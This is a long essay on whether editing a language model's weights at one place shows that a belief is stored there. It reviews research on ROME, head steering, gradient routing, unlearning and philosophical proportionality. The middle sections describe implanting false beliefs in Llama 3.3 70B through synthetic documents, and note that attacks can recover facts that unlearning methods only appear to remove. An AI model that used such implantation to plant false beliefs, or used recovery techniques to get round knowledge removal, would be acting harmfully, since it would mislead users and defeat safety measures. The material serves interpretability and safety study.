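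## Whether changing a belief at a place shows that it is stored there

Suppose that an edit to layer 17 passes every test for side effects. The model now places the Space Needle in Paris, changes its answers about the country and the nearest river to match, and gives the same height as before. It is tempting to argue:

1. An edit to layer 17 changed the belief.
2. So the model stored the belief in layer 17.

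Changing a network's belief by editing one place doesn't show that the belief was stored there, because the edit could either correct the stored belief or override it from elsewhere. Similarly, a publisher could fix a guidebook's misprint about the Space Needle by correcting it on page 17, where it appears, or by gluing a correction slip inside the front cover. Readers would end up with the same belief either way, so you can't tell from their belief which method the publisher used.

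### Edits that succeed where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME works best at the layers where causal tracing finds a fact. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, but tracing pointed to different layers for different facts, and for many facts it pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

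For each fact, the researchers ran ROME separately at nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

For example, an edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" as the location of a university in Madrid from 0.01 to 0.98 scores 0.97 / 0.99 = 0.98.

If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, its scores should be higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

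Part of the reason is that success varied little between layers. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, a second set of facts, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. The high scores also make it hard to infer where a belief is stored, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is almost no evidence that the belief is stored there.

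A rough calculation makes this clearer. Suppose that exactly one of the 28 layers stores the fact and that each is equally likely to be the one, so layer 17 starts with a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%. Suppose also that an edit works 99% of the time at the layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time elsewhere. After a successful edit to layer 17, Bayes' rule gives

P(stored in layer 17 | edit worked) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 27 × 0.96) = 0.037

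The successful edit raises the probability that the belief is stored at the edited place from 3.6% to 3.7%. If edits elsewhere worked only 5% of the time, the same success would raise it to 42%.

Hase and colleagues also considered whether knowing where a fact is might help with some other kind of edit. They tried four:

- changing the answer to whatever the model says when noise hides the subject
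- erasing the true answer
- making the true answer more probable
- forcing the model to give the true answer even when noise hides the subject

Forcing is the kind of edit most similar to causal tracing, because both start from a noisy subject and aim to recover the true answer. It was the only partial success: tracing explained about 3% of the variation in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained, compared with at most about 1.5% for the other kinds of edit. Even for forcing, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

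They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what the model accumulates over five or ten other layers, before or after it. They hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This surprised them because swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins the model, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream should matter.

They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, namely where activations carry a fact and where a change would alter what the model says. This seems right, but it limits what their experiment shows. Because tracing doesn't directly measure which weights store a fact, a poor match between tracing and editing can't establish that ROME edits the wrong weights. It shows that a fact can be carried in one place and changeable in another. To find out whether a fact can also be stored in one place and changeable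 in another, researchers need a network in which they already know where the facts are stored.

### Random attention heads

A defender of the inference could say that ROME's edits are too large, because it rewrites a whole matrix, and that a small enough edit would work only in the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* on truthfulness, a general tendency rather than a single belief. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

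They chose heads as an earlier study had, by training a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones and selecting the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Then they steered each selected head by adding the difference between its average activations for truthful and untruthful answers. They scored the model's new answers as truthfulness times informativeness, because a model that refused every question would never say anything false.

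With this simple intervention, the chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. On its own, this comparison would be good grounds for thinking that the chosen heads were special.

But the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The researchers used the same activations to choose heads and to design the intervention, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor steering vector. To give every head its best chance, Wang and Veitch used training to search for the most effective edit at each set of heads. If o is the list of outputs from all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that turns them into a contribution to the residual stream, the edit is

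new stream = old stream + (a · o) Wb

Here b is the change to the heads' outputs, and the weighted sum a · o sets its strength for each input. Training adjusts a and b to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones, and b stays at zero for every head outside the chosen set.

These optimized edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as tuning the whole model (in practice, the matrices that combine the heads' outputs in every layer). But they often worked just as well on the random sets, so their success on the chosen heads isn't strong evidence that truthfulness is in those heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, 5 matched tuning the whole model, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

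This means that a successful edit doesn't show where something is stored, even when the edit is tiny and works as well as any edit could. If five heads out of 24 would each pass the test, presumably many more of the 1,024 would too, so passing it can't show that the model's truthfulness is located in any one of them.

The success of edits to random heads doesn't show that truthfulness has no location. An optimized edit may add a new behaviour without altering the state that produced the old one. Edits to random heads might also have succeeded partly by using information from other heads. Wang and Veitch restricted b to the chosen heads but describe no such restriction on a, so the strength of an edit to one head could depend on the activity of all 32 heads in its layer.

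There was also a small sign that the heads with accurate probes differ from the rest. Editing them was slightly more effective at changing the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed list of true and false answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have more to do with a model's knowledge than with its output, though they don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

Researchers still sometimes infer from edits where things are located in a network. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) score each attention head and MLP neuron by how closely its average output aligns with a steering vector, then strengthen or weaken those with the most extreme scores. With performance on other tasks held equal, this improved truthfulness by 9.8% more than the best steering method did. They say the edits also reveal which components govern a behaviour. The improvement is good evidence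 that the method gives better control, but showing that these components govern the behaviour requires a comparison with edits optimized for other components.

### Whether the edit changed a belief

The inference is also weak at an earlier step, because many edits that change a model's answer don't change its belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures how deeply a model believes an implanted false fact by testing whether the model applies the fact in other tasks, keeps to it under challenge, and represents it internally as it represents true facts.

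They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, and some were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They compared three methods:

- Prompting: they told the model the false fact in the most convincing prompt they could find.
- Direct weight editing: they used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to leave other stored facts undisturbed.
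- Synthetic documents: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other texts from a world where the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied it, the researchers asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. To challenge the false fact, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against it for four turns.

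Direct weight editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents used the fact widely and defended it, except when the fact was absurd. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

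The internal evidence was more mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most facts implanted by prompts or documents as true, and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the two sets apart. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed the most plausible ones implanted through documents. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the facts they identified, because the probes seem to have responded to how surprising the synthetic documents made their claims sound.

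Slocum and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt step 1 of the argument in many cases. If an edit makes a model say that cakes bake at 450°F but its oven code still uses 350°F, the edit has not located the belief, whichever layer it changed. Training on documents, the method that changed beliefs most successfully, doesn't help locate them either, because it could change weights throughout the model.

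The difference between the two methods' results could come from what each taught the model rather than from which weights it changed. AlphaEdit takes facts one sentence at a time, so the researchers had to split each detailed story into separate claims, while the documents spelled out many of the story's consequences. The comparison therefore doesn't show that local edits must be shallow. Training on the same documents while letting only layer 17 change would be a cleaner test.

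### Putting knowledge in chosen weights

Researchers can already control which weights learn from which texts. In ordinary training, an algorithm computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much a small increase in that weight would raise the network's error on an example. Training then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the rule is

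change in weight = −(step size) × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets the example change the weight as usual, and a mask of 0 prevents it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate network that received only the last 16 could rebuild 5 to 9, but for the other digits it produced nearly the same blur every time.

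In another experiment, researchers trained a language model so that, in its middle layers, learning to predict the word "California" affected only one dimension of the residual stream. After training, adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California. The words most closely aligned with the dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the training had restricted only "California" to it. The researchers call this absorption. Once the chosen part of the network supplies something useful for predicting related words, the model makes fewer errors on them, so training does less to build the same thing elsewhere.

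Absorption also helped researchers make knowledge removable. They routed training updates on 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model, then deleted those neurons. At first, the deletion damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on virology. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two virology texts, the model's error was 0.182 above its original level on virology but only 0.032 above on ordinary text. The increase on virology was almost the same when the 20 routed words were left out of the measurement, so the neurons had absorbed more than those words.

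Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by applying the masks directly to the gradients of weights. They also switched off the reserved weights during some of the training on other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

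If such a model relearns biology after very little training, the knowledge was probably still there. A standard unlearning method trains an ordinary model to stop using what it knows, and a model treated this way regained its original performance on biology within 50 steps. The model with its reserved weights deleted took 350 steps, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The reserved-weights method made training on other subjects about 5% to 6% less efficient.

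One experiment measured how much knowledge leaked outside the weights reserved for it in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. When 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled, and so unmasked, the model without its reserved weights knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though all the models were small by current standards.

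*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters by adding a small module to each MLP block for each special subject. It measured a model's ability in a subject as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error, so a score of 1 means equal to the ordinary model. On children's stories, models scored 0.95 on special topics with the right module switched on, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On stories about deadlines, one of the topics whose module was off, the score was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model. Predicting a story about a deadline presumably depends mostly on ordinary English, which the module doesn't need to hold.

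These results support the hypothesis that many places could store a fact, because training put the same kind of knowledge wherever the researchers chose. They also provide independent knowledge of where something is stored, which the experiments on GPT-J lacked. They don't show where an ordinary network stores knowledge of biology or Spanish.

### Testing edits against known storage

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether methods for removing facts change the weights that hold those facts. They randomly selected 1,200 people from an existing collection of made-up profiles and divided them into six groups. The profiles include phone numbers, birth cities, email addresses and driver's licences. For each group, they picked a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Training on texts about a group's members could change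 only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. They did this with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

If researchers know in advance which weights store a fact, they don't have to judge one localization method by whether it agrees with another. Two methods could agree and both be wrong. Boglioni and colleagues add that the neurons such methods pick out are often shared by many memorized texts, which would also make them a poor standard.

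The leading methods for removing facts looked successful when judged by the models' answers, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and further attacks could recover the facts. When the researchers specified which weights a simple method should change, it removed the facts thoroughly and made them hard to recover.

This is the most direct evidence against the inference. An edit can change what a model says about a fact while largely missing the weights where the fact is known to be stored. Where the fact is stored still matters, because the removal lasted when the edit changed those weights.

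Each set of weights held the facts about a whole group of people, so the experiment doesn't locate one person's phone number. The chosen weights store what distinguishes that fact from others, but the model also needs many other weights to understand a question about the number and write the answer.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a hypothesis about where to edit ordinary models, for which nobody knows the right place in advance. A model may look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, at an earlier stage than the one that extracts it for the answer. Methods that measure effects on the output can point to either stage. Editing the extraction stage would leave the sport in the residual stream, where another prompt or a later attack might extract it another way. An edit to the lookup stage should therefore be more likely to last.

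### What would settle a claim

The claim "the fact is in layer 17" is too vague to test. A researcher should specify which prompts it covers and whether it means that a probe can read the fact there, that activations there affect the answer, or that changing the weights there changes the belief. The researcher should also specify the kind of component and how much of it the edit is allowed to change, because one attention head and one MLP matrix differ in size, and an edit that is allowed to change half the network will succeed nearly anywhere.

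The first step is to test whether the place is necessary for the belief. If layer 17 stores the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle, removing the layer's contribution should remove the belief, once the researcher has dealt with any back-up copies. The model should stop saying "Seattle" and also fail on reworded and indirect questions, and it should take about as long to relearn the fact as a similar model that never learned it. But necessity alone proves little, because damaging the vector for the token "Needle" would also remove the belief, even though the belief isn't stored there.

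A test of sufficiency would copy the relevant weights from layer 17 into a version of the model that had never learned where the Space Needle is, and check whether that version then gave the right location. The modules that Roland and colleagues trained come close to this, since switching one on restores the model's knowledge of that module's subject. The result always depends on the rest of the network, because the same weights would probably be useless in a model that represented landmarks differently. But a transplant is better evidence than an optimized edit, because it adds only what the original layer contained, while optimization can add new information.

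For a fair comparison, the researcher should make the best possible edit at layer 17 and at many randomly chosen places of the same size, and report all the results. If Wang and Veitch had reported only the simple intervention, their 16 heads would have seemed special. If editing layer 17 works no better than editing most other layers, a successful edit there is no reason to think that it stores the belief.

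If an edit makes a model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, the change should also spread to related beliefs. It should show up when the model plans a trip, estimates a taxi fare from the Louvre to the Space Needle, or argues with someone who says it is in Seattle. If the edit changes only how the model completes one sentence, researchers have at best located a way of producing that completion.

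It would make sense to try all of these tests first on models like those of Boglioni and colleagues, where the location of the facts is known. Some tests might miss them. Each group's weights were scattered at random through nearly the whole network, so a method that compares layers would probably find that no layer stood out, even though the facts had a precise location. If no layer stood out for the Space Needle fact in an ordinary model, that would be a reason to give up the claim about layer 17, but not to conclude that the fact had no specific location.

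## Which level of description a belief should be located at

Proportionality requires a description of a cause to include the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more. Suppose two neurons in layer 17 are responsible for a network's answer "Paris". Naming the layer identifies the right region but is too broad, because it includes thousands of neurons that make no difference to the answer. Naming only one of the two neurons is too narrow, because the other also matters.

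### Sophie the pigeon

Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red things. When she pecks at a scarlet target, the proportional explanation is that the target was red. Saying it was scarlet is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one, and saying it was coloured is too general, since she ignores blue ones.

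*Proportionality* (2021) attributes to Yablo the view that the claim about red is true and the claim about scarlet is false. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reads Yablo more mildly and counts both claims as true, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking. On this view, the claim about scarlet is a worse explanation because it omits that other reds would also have caused the pecking.

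In 2010 Woodward proposed that a description of a cause should show when each possible state of the effect would occur, and should not distinguish between states of the cause that have the same effect. Under the 2018 version, which drops the second requirement, a claim is better the more fully it represents what the effect depends on. Listing every shade and saying which ones make Sophie peck would then do as well as saying "red", so the coarser description is allowed but not required.

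Conditional irrelevance justifies the coarser description. A low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant if it can affect the outcome but makes no further difference once the higher-level value is fixed. For example, changing the shade of a target can stop Sophie from pecking, but not if the target stays red. Similarly, once we fix a gas's temperature and a few other large-scale quantities, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves its large-scale behaviour the same.

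Woodward points out that this condition is stronger than multiple realizability. A belief could be realized in many ways in a network and still fail to meet the condition if two of them led to different answers.

Woodward defends higher-level explanations partly by arguing that nobody can produce the low-level ones. No economist, for example, can derive stock prices from particle physics. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because researchers have the complete low-level description and can run it. But each run shows only what would happen under one change. Woodward requires an explanation to show how the outcome depends on other factors, and a list of billions of weights doesn't show this.

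### When one level excludes another

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) took a stricter view. On their account, F causes G only if both of these are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

The target's being red meets both conditions. Its being scarlet fails the condition about absence, because the target might have been crimson instead, and the pigeon would still have pecked. So red is the cause of the pecking, and this higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, scarlet. A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one. Neil McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (2017), describes Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet. For Alice, red fails the condition about presence, and scarlet is the cause.

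According to List and Menzies, the cause is the higher-level state rather than the lower-level one when the causal relation is realization-insensitive, meaning that the effect follows whichever lower-level state realizes the higher-level one. If they are right, they have reversed the argument that beliefs cause nothing, since a belief could cause an answer that the exact activations did not cause.

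McDonnell thinks this is a bad way to defend mental causes. List and Menzies rely on the plausibility of Woodward's theory, but Woodward has explicitly denied that causes must be proportional to their effects. Their strict condition is also unnecessary for defending mental causes because, as Woodward argues, a belief and the activations that realize it can both cause an answer.

In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) doubt that realization-insensitivity is common. If a mental state leads to another with probability 0.7 when one neural state realizes it and 0.69 when a different one does, even that small difference makes the relation sensitive to how the mental state is realized. The same is probably true of language models, because most changes to their activations alter next-token probabilities at least slightly.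 Insensitivity is more likely if the effect is which answer the model ranks first.

### Two units and the answer "Paris"

Suppose that two units in a network each take a value from 0 to 3. Each is set independently, with all values equally likely. The network answers "Paris" if they add up to at least 3, and "Rome" otherwise. Of the 16 possible pairs, 10 give "Paris". Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The uncertainty in the answer is

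H(answer) = −(10/16) log₂(10/16) − (6/16) log₂(6/16) = 0.954 bits

Someone who knows only the first unit's value should give "Paris" a probability of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 when that value is 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. On average this leaves 0.656 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the first unit supplies about 0.30 of the 0.95 bits needed to determine it. The exact pair, the sum, and the yes-or-no fact that the sum is at least 3 each supply all 0.95 bits. They differ in idle detail, which is the uncertainty about the cause that remains once the answer is known.

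| Description of the cause | Bits in total | Bits about the answer | Idle bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first unit | 2 | 0.30 | 1.70 | 0.11 |
| Exact pair of values | 4 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.24 |
| Sum | 2.66 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 0.36 |
| Whether the sum is at least 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

The last column uses a measure of proportionality from Gebharter and Eronen:

score = I(cause; effect) / H(cause, effect)

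Here I is the information the cause gives about the effect, and H is their joint uncertainty. This fits an earlier proposal by Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, who looked for causes that give as much information about the effect, with as little irrelevant detail, as possible. The probabilities have to come from interventions on the cause. Otherwise a unit that merely copied the answer would also score 1.

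Only the yes-or-no fact contains no irrelevant detail, and it depends on both units together. If we plot the pairs on a four-by-four grid, the fact is true at the ten points on or above a diagonal line, which form a region of the two units' joint space. Once we know whether a pair is in that region, nothing else about the units matters. For example, changing them from (3, 0) to (2, 2) makes no difference, because both points are in the region.

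However, the yes-or-no fact is the best description only if detail that doesn't affect the answer counts against the others. On Woodward's 2018 version of proportionality, it ties with the sum and the exact pair, if each comes with a rule for which values lead to "Paris". Gebharter and Eronen's measure of specificity, which is how much control a cause gives over its effect, also produces a tie. It divides the information that the cause gives about the effect by the effect's uncertainty, which comes to 0.31 for the first unit and 1 for the yes-or-no fact, the sum and the exact pair. They argue that specificity is more relevant than proportionality to whether higher-level causes are at all independent of lower-level ones. I think the example supports them, because a researcher who can set the exact pair gains no further control over the answer by setting the yes-or-no fact.

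### From neurons to whole models

Localization claims usually name a part of a network without saying which differences in its activity matter. Proportionality applies only to claims that specify both the part and the differences. A single neuron is too narrow if the answer depends on a total across several neurons, as it does in the example. It can also be too broad, because some differences in its activation may not affect the answer. If every activation above 5 leads to "Paris", the answer is the same whether the activation is 6 or 7.

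A single attention head is too narrow a place to locate the belief if several heads bring the city's name to the last token and the answer depends on their combined output. If one head copies everything about a landmark, including its height and age, the whole head is too broad, because only the part of its output about the city is relevant.

A direction is often a better choice than a head or layer because it leaves out most of the other things the head or layer represents. A direction is still too narrow if the model uses a different one when the question is reworded. It is too broad if all that matters is whether the activations are past some point along it. In the example, the sum of the two units is a position along the direction (1, 1), and its exact value makes no difference beyond whether it is past that point.

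A whole layer is nearly always too broad for a single fact, since its activations represent much else, including the language of the prompt. It can also be too narrow, if several layers each contribute part of the answer. The whole model includes almost everything relevant except the prompt and the model's surroundings, but most of its weights are irrelevant to the fact about the Space Needle. A description of the whole system may be right for other behaviour, such as the early queen moves of Dennett's chess program.

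The best level also depends on which behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Suppose each possible sum in the two-unit network gives "Paris" a different probability, and the researcher wants to explain this probability instead of the answer. The sum then scores 1, the exact pair 0.66 and the yes-or-no fact only 0.36. The yes-or-no fact is now too coarse, even though the network is the same.

This matters for beliefs because a belief is supposed to explain more than one answer. A yes-or-no variable for "Paris" may explain how the model completes a single sentence. To explain what it says about the tower's country, the nearest river and how to get there, researchers would need a variable that also distinguishes Rome from Oslo. *Mental Effects* (2024) starts instead from a given cause and examines how finely to describe its effects. A researcher who has found an influential direction would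 more naturally ask this question, to learn whether the direction affects only the word "Paris", everything the model says about the tower, or everything it says about France.

A researcher's purpose may even justify leaving out details that do make a difference. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than others to cause lung cancer. A variable that records the brand would then be more informative, but someone who only wants to avoid cancer can reasonably ignore the brand and not smoke. In the two-unit network, checking whether the first unit is at least 2 gives the correct answer for 12 of the 16 pairs. That might be accurate enough for a rough monitor, but it would be a poor reason to locate the belief in the first unit.

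### Which descriptions may compete

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the result depends on which variables we allow at the start. Suppose we describe Sophie's targets with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Every change in this variable changes whether she pecks, so by Woodward's 2010 standard it is as good as "red or not red", even though it doesn't cover crimson or green targets.

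Interpretability researchers can easily make this mistake, because patching experiments often compare just two prompts. Suppose the second unit is 0 on both prompts, while the first is 3 on one and 0 on the other. If the prompts are equally common, the first unit now scores 1 instead of 0.11. The measures cannot avoid depending on how common each state is. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show in *Measuring causal specificity* that a cause's specificity is not well defined until someone specifies the probability of each of its states.

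McDonald (a different person from McDonnell), in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that a variable's values must be exhaustive, so that one of them always applies, and exclusive, so that no two apply at once. "Scarlet or cyan" is not exhaustive if the target could be green. It would be exhaustive, and a perfectly good variable, near a paint factory that made only those two colours.

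This is a good reply, but it requires accepting that proportionality is relative to a range of possibilities. A result from two prompts is correct for a model that will only receive those two prompts. Researchers who want to make a claim about ordinary use have to say which prompts count as ordinary use and sample from them.

Franklin-Hall also argues that requiring exhaustive variables makes explanations far too general. If food, tickling or electrical stimulation of the brain would also make Sophie peck, the best cause would seem to be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". Woodward answers that these are different variables, not values of a single one, because an experimenter can set each of them separately. They also work by separate routes, since a blindfold would block the effect of red targets but not the effect of tickling.

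Woodward's answer is persuasive for pigeons, but it raises a doubt about the yes-or-no fact in the "Paris" example. A researcher can set the two units separately and can cut the connection from one unit to the output. With the first unit cut off, the pair (0, 3) still gives "Paris" and (3, 0) doesn't, although both add up to 3. Predicting what the damaged network will do requires the exact values. So a description that includes only the detail needed to predict the intact network may leave out detail needed to predict the damaged one.

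Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober (2012) object that disproportionate causes are still causes. In their example, Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 merely because 22 would have had the same result. Likewise, if the two units are at (2, 2), those exact values caused the answer "Paris", even though other pairs would have done so too. This seems to me a decisive objection to excluding the lower-level cause. Woodward's 2018 version avoids the objection because it doesn't require different causes to have different effects.

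McDonald defends the strict version against the objection that it seems to make consuming hemlock, rather than drinking it, the proportional cause of Socrates' death, since he would also have died if he had eaten it. McDonald replies that when we say drinking it killed him, we normally assume that the alternative was not drinking it. If his jailer was going to give him either hemlock leaves or a hemlock drink, it would be natural to say that consuming it killed him. That may be right about ordinary speech, but for a network it would mean that whether a set of activations caused an answer depended on which alternatives a researcher had in mind.

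Back-up causes create a further difficulty for proportionality, which the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* traces to Yablo and McDonnell. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. Suzy's throw is not proportional to the breaking, because the window would have broken either way, yet her throw is what broke it. The same problem arises for an attention head with a back-up. If researchers required causes to be proportional, they would have to say that the head that supplied "Mary" in GPT-2 small was not a cause of the answer, just because other heads would have taken over.

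### A location or a description

Even if all these objections have answers, proportionality determines only how finely to describe the states of a place in a network, not which place to choose. If a layer's activations across all token positions determine the answer, we can sort its possible states into those that lead to "Paris" and those that don't. The group that a state belongs to then carries exactly the information in the answer, so this description scores 1. We can do the same with the next layer, or with the prompt itself, by sorting prompts according to the answer they produce.

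Some of these descriptions are contrived, and the survey discusses excluding many of them by requiring a cause to be cohesive. One version of this requirement is that a straight path between any two states in the region never leaves it. The region where the two units add up to at least 3 meets this requirement, but the set of all prompts that get the answer "Paris" probably would not. Cohesion also depends on which states count as close to each other, and the survey leaves open how to choose that measure of closeness. In a network, the best guide is probably what later neurons can easily respond to, such as a weighted sum of activations rather than an arbitrary list of states.

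Proportionality selects the most useful description of a cause for a given behaviour and range of prompts, but only further experiments can show whether that description corresponds to a location. In the two-unit network, researchers could look for a later neuron that receives input from both units and becomes active only when their sum is at least 3. If setting that neuron changed the answer, and changing the units while holding the neuron fixed did not, the yes-or-no fact would be located in that single neuron. If there were no such neuron, and the output depended directly on the two units, the smallest location for the fact would be the pair.

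To locate a belief about the Space Needle, researchers would first decide which answers, on which prompts, the belief is supposed to explain. They would then look for a variable in layer 17 that accounts for those answers and test it in two ways. Holding the variable fixed while varying the rest of the layer should leave the answers the same, and changing only the variable should change them all. If the variable passed both tests, and the same tests failed in earlier layers, that would be good evidence that layer 17 is the first to carry the belief in a form that later layers use.

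## Whether there is only one correct account of where a belief is

Suppose one researcher finds a variable for the Space Needle's city in layer 17, another finds one in layer 9 by translating the activations differently, and both variables pass every test. Either one researcher has missed something, or there can be several correct accounts of where a network's beliefs are. Philosophers had a similar worry about computation long before researchers looked for facts in language models.

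### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. On that view, an object runs a program if someone can match the object's states, in order, to the program's states. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. If a program goes through states A, B, A and C, one can label the rock's first four temperatures "A", "B", "A" and "C", and on this view the rock has run the program. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar.

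Chalmers replied that running a program takes more than going through the right sequence of states. Most programs have states with several parts, such as the variables B₁ and B₂ in the same-different algorithm. For Chalmers, an object runs the program only if it has a part for each of these, and the parts affect one another as the program specifies. The rock doesn't run the program, because changing one part of it wouldn't change the later "states" in the specified way. Causal abstraction has the same requirement, stated in terms of interventions, so it might seem to avoid the problem Putnam and Searle raised.

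### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it isn't safe if researchers may translate a network's activations in any way they like. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that performs the task. The match covers every intervention that copies values from runs on other inputs. The assumptions are:

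- The possible inputs form a list, though the list may be endless. This is true of text and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They also found no exceptions among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network.
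- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it. A language model may have a few words it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with a place to spare in each layer. Large models easily meet this condition for simple algorithms.
- The network always gets the answer right. Taken literally, this is the least realistic assumption for a language model, though it may hold for an easy task.

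The proof works because a network has far more possible activations than it ever uses. In the same-different task with 16 possible inputs, numbered 1 to 16, no two inputs give the same activations. A researcher can therefore translate a layer's activations into a code, with (1, 1) for input 1, (2, 2) for input 2, and so on. The first number can stand for B₁, because the input's number determines whether its first pair is the same.

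The researcher copies the first number from a run on input 7 into a run on input 3. The resulting code, (7, 3), doesn't belong to any input, so the researcher can choose which activations it translates back into. The algorithm determines what the answer should be when B₁ comes from input 7 and everything else comes from input 3. If that answer is "yes", the researcher picks unused activations that make the later layers answer "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many because a small enough change to them leaves the answer the same. Doing this for all 240 mixed codes gives a perfect match, and the same method works for any other algorithm for the task.

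In effect, the translation runs the algorithm, while the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and turn the chosen activations into answers. The code is like Block's look-up table, with an entry for every intervention instead of every conversation. Interventionism alone gives no grounds for denying that the network really runs the algorithm because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, the researcher still has complete control over the algorithm's variables, as in the harder same-different circuit.

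Someone could defend Chalmers's account by requiring vehicles to be physically separate parts, which would exclude the code because each of its numbers depends on all the activations in the layer. But this requirement would also exclude the direction for p in the "p and q" network, which depends on several neurons, and most of the vehicles that researchers have found in trained networks.

### Perfect matches in untrained networks

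The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for translations using a version of distributed alignment search that can use an invertible neural network instead of a rotation. They first tried it on a same-different network with three layers of 16 neurons.

With rotations, an algorithm that compares both pairs separately matched the network much less closely in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons are located early in the network. The same algorithm matched almost perfectly in every layer with the non-linear translations, so those results didn't indicate where the comparisons are located.

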